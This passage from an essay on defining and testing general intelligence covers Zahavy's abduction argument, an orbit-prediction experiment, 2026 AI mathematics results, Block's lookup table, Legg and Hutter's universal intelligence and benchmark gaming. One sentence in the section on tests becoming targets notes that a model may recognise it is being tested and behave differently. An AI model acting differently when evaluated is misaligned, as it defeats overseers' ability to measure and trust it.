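| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 47 |
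| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 725 |

GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29% of the time, so nobody would have expected it to derive general relativity. Machina Mirabilis is far smaller than GPT-3 and can take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at once. Its failure is almost no evidence of what a model the size of Astra could do with the same knowledge.

Running the test on such a model is difficult because the strongest models were trained on Einstein's papers and thousands of textbooks about them, while a model trained only on old text has much less to learn from. Developers might make up the difference with large amounts of artificial text meant to exclude modern physics, but a modern model would probably have to write that text and could leave hints of modern physics in it.

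### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a bigger model would also fail. He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Semmelweis's discovery illustrates them.

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Matter from corpses causes fever, and this doctor has it on his hands | His patients are in danger of fever |
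| Induction | Death records from many wards | Wards run by doctors have more deaths |
| Abduction | An unexplained difference between two clinics | Doctors carry something invisible on their hands |

Deduction is the only one that guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Induction extends a pattern in the data to new cases. Abduction proposes an explanation that may involve things the data never mention. Zahavy's argument has the following steps:

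1. General relativity depends on new axioms, such as the equivalence principle.
2. Einstein could not have deduced them, because axioms are where deduction starts.
3. He could not have reached them by induction, because hardly any data conflicted with Newton's theory.
4. He therefore reached them by abduction, using imagined physical experience.
5. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction.
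6. So a language model could not have invented general relativity.

The second step is true but leaves out how much deduction can contribute. Special relativity implies that no influence travels faster than light, while in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. A system could deduce without new data that the two theories conflict and that one of them needs replacing, but it would still have to think of the replacement.

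The third step has good historical support. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy also describes increasingly precise tests, which had confirmed to about one part in a billion that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Newton's theory fitted this result perfectly but left it as an unexplained coincidence. A system that only tries to reduce its errors would have found none here, and so would have had no reason to look further.

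Something else has to direct the search, and the writer Ian Leslie, commenting on Zahavy's paper, suggests that scientists' deepest convictions do. Michael Faraday believed that God had made an orderly creation, so he expected apparently separate forces to be connected. Einstein also believed that the universe was a unified whole. If a system needs such convictions, it could in principle acquire them from text.

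The fourth step gives physical sensation too large a role. In a lift three metres wide that accelerates as fast as objects fall on Earth, a ray of light takes a hundred-millionth of a second to cross. In that time it falls behind the lift by

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

which is less than a third of the width of a proton. No one has ever felt or seen anything like this. Einstein reasoned that the light must bend, and a person can follow his reasoning from a written description.

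The fifth step is the weakest, because Zahavy's definition of abduction covers two abilities. One is choosing the best explanation from known possibilities, as a doctor does when diagnosing measles. Language models do this when they infer from an error message which line of a program is wrong. The other is proposing a new kind of explanation, as Semmelweis did. Only the second is the "jump", so the argument needs evidence that models can't do it. Einstein's case shows that the jump is not deduction or simple induction, but it doesn't show that a model could never make it by generating many ideas and testing their consequences.

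Zahavy's remedy is to connect language models to simulations of the physical world. In *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, a commentary with a Chinese translation of the paper, 冷眸 (Leng Mou, 2026) explains that a system would need to act in the simulation and see what would have happened had it acted differently. The system could then try out its ideas, which would be useful even if it doesn't need sensation to have them.

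### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

An experiment on planetary orbits gives more direct evidence of the gap between prediction and explanation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found mathematical rules that described how planets move. Newton later explained them with a single law:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

The gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. The same law covers planets, tides and falling apples.

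In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (July 2025, though Zhang places the experiment a year later), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether an AI model would make the same step. They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict them accurately. They then gave it a small amount of information about the forces and examined how it applied this to new cases. If the model had learned Newton's law, its answers should follow that law. Finally, they used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described the model's answers.

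The resulting law was nonsensical. Zhang adds that the model produced different incorrect laws of gravity for different solar systems.

A program can make good predictions without using the law that governs the motion. If a planet returns to the same place every 88 days, the program can predict its position next year by looking up where it was in earlier orbits. It needs no concept of force. But it would be useless for a new planet or a falling apple, so the best way to tell whether a system has a concept is to test it on problems of a different kind. In support of this, Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the same law.

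The experiment doesn't show that AI cannot discover laws. The orbit model learned only to continue paths, whereas a modern agent can write down a formula, test it against the data and try another. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa said the team was asking only whether models had so far gone from making predictions to understanding the world, not whether they could.

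### New ideas in the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the best examples of AI systems that may have invented something. Most of the results answer questions that people had already asked, so they don't meet Hassabis's standard. But solving a hard problem can require a new concept, and mathematicians have commented on how much was new in several of the proofs.

#### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. In a grid of whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3) all have length 5, as do their mirror images. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1, which gives almost 6*n* pairs when *n* is large. A point far from the edge also has 36 neighbours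 at distance 65, so shrinking the grid by a factor of 65 instead gives almost 18*n* pairs.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. He expected the largest possible number of pairs to grow more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for every fixed positive δ. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed positive δ and infinitely many *n*.

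Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, calls the solution "spectacular" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) and writes that probably every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author of the orbit experiment, considers the solution a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, but says that, unlike Einstein's leap, it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

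A second AI system's result supports his view that the ingredients were available. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness in which many agents work on a problem and pass on partial results and failed attempts. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the harness arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. Both solutions use towers of number systems that number theorists had studied for decades. The new step was connecting these towers to points in a plane, which in the terms used earlier for unfamiliar concepts is a new combination rather than a new basic part.

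#### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. For example, one rule sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate undoes it. The conjecture was that if such a rule stretches every tiny region by the same nonzero factor, other polynomials can always undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

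Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. So the model must have had some way to narrow the search. That might have been a new idea, but the counterexample is a list of polynomials, which doesn't show how the model found it. A counterexample is weaker evidence of invention than an explanation, because it settles a question without showing why the answer is correct.

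#### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the hardest of the three results and the one most people expected to need new concepts. In March 2026 Tao predicted that solving such a problem would take either an entirely new branch of mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had yet connected. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls this prediction and writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, although they are still working to understand it.

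The Riemann proof may still have needed new connections between fields. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of its links joined steps from different fields. Zador compares the approach to Deep Blue's at chess, a huge search that no person could carry out. The sorting was automatic and Zador is not a mathematician, so these figures are rough.

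One part of the proof shows how hard it is to say who invented what. It adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. His method needs functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The proof creates one with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude did much of the inventing and suggested how long the chain should be, but Levent Alpöge guided the work towards this analogy.

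Mathematicians also cannot fully judge a proof they don't yet understand. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in computer-checked mathematics, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that AI proofs have not done so. This is a good objection to calling the result a triumph of understanding, but it concerns what people have gained, and a system could have a new idea before anyone else grasped it. Investigators could test whether Claude had such an idea by seeing whether it uses the same chain of theta lifts to solve a different problem.

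Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know next, so understanding matters for invention too. A system that proves theorems on request but never identifies the new questions a proof raises would meet only part of the criterion.

#### Earlier results with clearer origins

Mathematicians have been more definite about where the ideas behind some other results came from. Tristan Buckmaster told Scientific American that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba deserve credit for the key ideas behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so in that case people supplied the concept. But when an amateur used AI to solve a 60-year-old problem, the model seems to have used a method that was new for problems of that kind, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Tao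 said that the people who had tried the problem had all gone slightly wrong at the first step.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude made progress on the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic said Claude had extended the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions can be accurate, since most new ideas in mathematics extend older ones. There is therefore good evidence from 2026 that AI systems can combine ideas in new ways that experts had missed, but no clear case of one forming a new basic concept comparable to curved spacetime.

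### Einstein's rivals and AlphaGo's move

Almost every person would fail the Einstein test. About 1.7 billion people were alive in 1911, and several excellent physicists were working on gravity with the same knowledge as Einstein. Gunnar Nordström, for example, published a rival theory that was consistent with special relativity, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong and predicted no bending of light. Einstein took eight years and needed help from Marcel Grossmann, who showed him the mathematics of curved spaces. Passing the test therefore cannot be necessary for human-level generality, and failing it is almost no evidence that a system is only near-general.

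Passing the test could even count against generality. Suppose one in a million systems with ordinary human abilities in every field would discover general relativity, but one in a thousand near-general systems would, because many of them are superhuman at mathematics. A near-general system would then be 1,000 times as likely to pass, so a pass would be evidence that the system was brilliant but uneven rather than general. These numbers are invented, but AI systems already have uneven abilities like these.

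Narrow systems can produce original ideas. AlphaGo could only play Go, but in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol it played a move, now famous as move 37, that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 games. The move helped AlphaGo win, and professionals have since learned from the program's style. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37. Natural selection is a more extreme example of a narrow process producing something original, since it produced the eye without any intelligence.

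Go and mathematics both have a reliable way to check success. A program can play millions of games and learn from the winner of each, and Lean can check every step of a proof. The organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the Riemann proof within a day. Physics often has no such check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a proposed quantum theory of gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed with GPT-6 Astra in November. Its claims include recovering known results about black holes, but physicists still dispute it, and no program can settle the matter.

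A system could therefore invent freely in mathematics and be much worse at finding explanations in medicine, history or ordinary life. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test. That would cover a lot, including much of AI research, but not problems where the evidence takes decades to arrive or where the hardest part is deciding what a good answer would be.

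A fairer criterion would be whether a system can make the small inventions that ordinary people make. A mechanic may realise that a car stalls only on damp mornings and suspect a crack that lets in moisture. A parent may work out that a child's stomach aches come from worry about one lesson. Testers could study this ability in a simulated world with its own physics, where objects have a hidden property that affects how they move. After experimenting freely, without being told about the property, people and machines would have to predict what happens in a new arrangement where it matters.

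If most adults succeeded within an hour, a system's failure would be evidence that it lacked an ability most adults have. The test would still be limited, because whoever designed the world would already have thought of the hidden property. A system that had read enough physics might recognise the property as similar to mass or electric charge, and pass by choosing among familiar explanations.

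## Whether any test of behaviour could settle the question

Every criterion so far is based on what systems do, so two systems could get the same result even though only one has the ability being tested. For example, a system that recognises a familiar idea can give the same answer as one that invents it. Better tests reduce this problem, but some philosophers argue that no test of behaviour could remove it. Other critics doubt that general intelligence has a definite standard to meet, that a test stays useful once developers know about it, or that any line separates near-AGI from AGI.

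### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could hold any conversation of up to an hour without being intelligent. It works as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. An enormous team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies make sense.
2. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
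3. The interrogator replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth.

Block's machine only looks up stored replies. It always answers sensibly, but he writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He doesn't require a system to think as people do, and accepts that Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent.

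The argument applies to physical action as well as conversation. If a robot's senses have limited resolution, it can receive only a finite number of inputs in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a suitable action for every possible sequence of them. The robot would appear to learn, because each action would depend on everything that had happened so far. Therefore, no behavioural criterion for AGI is strictly sufficient.

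Nobody could build this machine, though. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. A branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say takes far less space, but it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches for 50 remarks.

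Follow-up questions matter because they make a table of prepared replies too large to store. On the same figures, a table of replies to single questions would have 10¹⁵ entries, or about 100 petabytes at 100 characters each, which a large company could store. A table covering every pair of questions would have 10³⁰ entries, far more than all the world's computers could hold. So if a system of known size keeps answering follow-up questions that nobody prepared for, it must be working out the answers by a method that needs less storage. Novelty and efficiency are therefore observable signs that a system is doing more than looking up answers.

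Block anticipated this reply. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block answers that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted his main point, because it is about what happens inside the machine. He also says that his machine only needs to be logically possible. Such a machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as behaviour, but a criterion for AGI only has to work on machines that somebody could build.

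Other writers reject his conclusion altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) say they do not care whether a system uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

Block's more modest suggestion, a hybrid of a fairly small number of stored conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, is a greater practical worry. A near-general system could resemble this, with trained skills for most of what testers ask and methods that work only in some fields. It could be small enough to build because it would have to cover only likely questions. Since testers can try only a finite number of tasks, it could match a general system's record until a tester happened to set a task it could not do.

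### Universal intelligence

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour would leave open how wide a range of tasks it must manage. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a range by including every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. They define the universal intelligence of a system as:

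Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The system, or "agent", which chooses actions from what has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| *E* | All computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
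| 2^(−*K*(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's overall score |

The weights favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The next table applies the formula to three environments with invented complexities. (A real description of chess would be much longer than ten bits.)

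| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a biased coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternate two buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Play chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.231** |

The simple learner scores far higher than the chess program, which plays perfectly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that records which actions brought rewards.

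Nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and *K* is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces some result requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computing can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but the investigator never knows how close it is.

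The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can greatly change an agent's score. For any behaviour that a program could follow, such as always pressing the same button, someone can design a language that gives most of the weight to a world in which any other action brings zero reward for ever. With a suitable language of this kind, an agent that always presses the button scores almost the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights, can score almost the minimum under different ones.

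Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple language to another would make little difference to highly intelligent machines, but admitted they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula also doesn't set a score at which a system counts as general. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, which nobody can build, and Legg and Hutter don't know where people fall on the scale. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

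### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Legg and Hutter's idea into a test that somebody could run. They objected that the simplest environments dominate Legg and Hutter's score. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly.

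Their test measures complexity by a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. It uses only environments in which the agent's actions always continue to affect its rewards and random actions earn zero on average. The procedure is:

1. Give the agent one of the simplest environments for a tiny period, such as a microsecond.
2. Record its average reward. Make the next environment more complex if the reward was positive, and simpler if it was negative.
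3. Allow half as much time again for the next environment, and never use the same environment twice.
4. Stop at any point and average the rewards. A longer test gives a more reliable score.

The time limit for each environment rises above one second after the first 35, which take about three seconds in total. A fast program can therefore start scoring almost at once, and a person can start soon afterwards. The examiner can give both the same test without needing to know in advance how quick or clever either is.

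In one proposed set of environments, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid with two other objects, Good and Evil, which repeat fixed patterns of movement. Nobody tells the agent the rules. Its reward rises as it gets closer to Good and falls as it gets closer to Evil, so it has to work out where each will go next. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games also have to discover the goal themselves.

*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) tried a simplified universal intelligence test on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the best action in each situation by trial and error. Q-learning performed worse as the environments became more complex, so the measure of complexity captured some of the difficulty. But when Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a similar test to people and Q-learning the same year, the two scored about the same. This was a serious false pass,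 because Q-learning cannot follow a conversation or learn a job. A short test can sample too little of what people can do, even if it draws on a very general theory.

### Whether people are general

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, show that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict whether the next is 0 or 1. Half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, so any rule for guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only by suiting the problems it meets. The theorems therefore rule out a system that beats every other at every conceivable task. They don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because it does not count all environments equally.

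In December 2025 the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough possible moves.

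Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, and that given enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. He also thought people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, was more remarkable than their imperfect play.

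Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are limited. For example, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, black-and-white pictures on a five-by-five grid. A rule for sorting them into two groups must assign each picture to one group or the other, so the number of possible rules has about ten million digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, and a person could learn a rule without one only by memorising millions of separate answers.

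LeCun is right that people are not universal learners, but failing to learn a rule with no pattern is hardly a gap in intelligence, since a learner could do better only by memorising more. Chess is stronger evidence for his view, because computers use its patterns much better than people do. Even so, AGI requires only that a machine can learn the range of tasks people can, and that range need not be universal.

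Hassabis's argument has a weakness too. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Learning a task requires finding a suitable program from experience, which is much harder than running one.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important they do and to fill gaps where people are incapable. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to skill-acquisition efficiency, so that criterion still applies even if the word "general" is dropped. The dispute does weaken the case for treating the human range as a natural stopping point. As Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point". Human ability is still a sensible standard for practical questions, such as whether a machine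 could learn any job that a person can.

### When the test becomes the target

Developers who know how their system will be tested can tailor it to that test. This happened with IQ tests long before language models. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program whose designers noticed that most questions came in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number, and wrote methods for several of those formats. Legg and Hutter point out that such a program could get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

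Legg and Hutter compare the problem to testing whether a sequence of digits is random. The digits of π pass many statistical tests of randomness, although a short program can produce them. If randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. They conclude that researchers should keep the definition and improve the tests. Anyone who defines AGI by a published criterion makes the mistake they describe.

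Such a contest developed over CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Whenever designers introduced a new type of distorted text, programmers wrote software to read it, and the designers made the next type harder. The harder puzzles kept out specialised programs for a while, but they also wrongly rejected more people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe predicted in 2010 that within 10 or 20 years people would need several attempts to solve a CAPTCHA.

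Keeping the questions secret delays training to the test but doesn't prevent it. A developer can't train directly on questions it hasn't seen, but each reported score still reveals something about them. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model, each of which would average 70% on questions of a certain type, and tries them all on the same 100 hidden questions. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will score about 81% by luck alone. The developer can also practise on invented questions in the same format, as is possible with ARC puzzles. And an examiner has to send the questions to the developer's computers if the model runs only there.

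A test that generates new questions for each candidate has no fixed set to memorise or leak. But if the generator is public, a developer can run it millions of times and train on the output. If it makes only coloured-grid puzzles, this training may produce a system that is good only at those puzzles. Training on a generator that drew fairly from everything people can learn would amount to training for general intelligence, but no such generator exists.

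Examiners could instead ask people to invent new kinds of task after the developer has stopped changing the model, as in a fair search for remaining gaps. But each kind of task would be new only once, and results from different years would be hard to compare.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it does in ordinary use.

### A threshold or a continuum

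Even a perfect test could not find a line between near-AGI and AGI if none exists. Some researchers think generality depends on a distinct mechanism that a system either has or lacks, which would create such a line. For comparison, adding a button to a calculator gives it one more function, but the ability to store and run programs gives a machine an unlimited range of functions at once. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines suggests a threshold of this kind. Agüera y Arcas places the threshold at the mastery of language.

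Others, like Chollet, think generality comes by degrees. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula likewise scores every system on one continuous scale. Legg, who expects AGI, also talks about stages. According to The Decoder, he said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

The two views predict different patterns of results:

| What investigators measure | If generality is a distinct mechanism | If generality comes by degrees |
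|---|---|---|
| Scores in unrelated fields | They jump together in one generation of models | They rise at different times and rates |
| Fields left out of training | They improve about as much as the others | They lag behind |
| Practice needed for a new skill | It falls sharply in every field | It falls slowly, and sooner in some fields |
| Remaining gaps | Most close at about the same time | They close one by one |

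A jump in one score is not enough to show a new mechanism, because steady progress can look sudden when a single mistake fails a whole task. If each task has 20 steps, a system that improves from 90% to 99% on each step goes from completing 12% of tasks to 82%. A better harness can also raise several scores at once without any change in the model.

A sudden change in how a system works does not have to make it general, either. The small networks that Raventós and colleagues trained crossed a real threshold when they began to learn new rules, but could still learn only linear ones.

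The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because Astra's release prompted the declarations that AGI had arrived. The last column shows how much of the gap between Sol's score and a perfect score Astra closed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 60% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
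| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |

All three scores rose, but by very different amounts, which fits the gradual view better. The comparison is rough because the tests use different scoring rules. A supporter of the threshold view could also say that Astra had gained a general mechanism but that poor vision or clumsy use of software held it back. If so, fixing those faults should raise its scores in many fields without further training in each.

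A developer could test the two views more directly by leaving several whole fields, such as music theory and contract law, out of the training of successive models. Investigators would teach each model the missing fields from the same short course and record how much practice it needed. If the amount fell suddenly from one model to the next, in every field at once, to about what people need, that would be strong evidence of a threshold, and the model that crossed it would be a good candidate for the first AGI. If it fell slowly and unevenly, people would have to choose where near-AGI ends, because they could not find the boundary by measurement.
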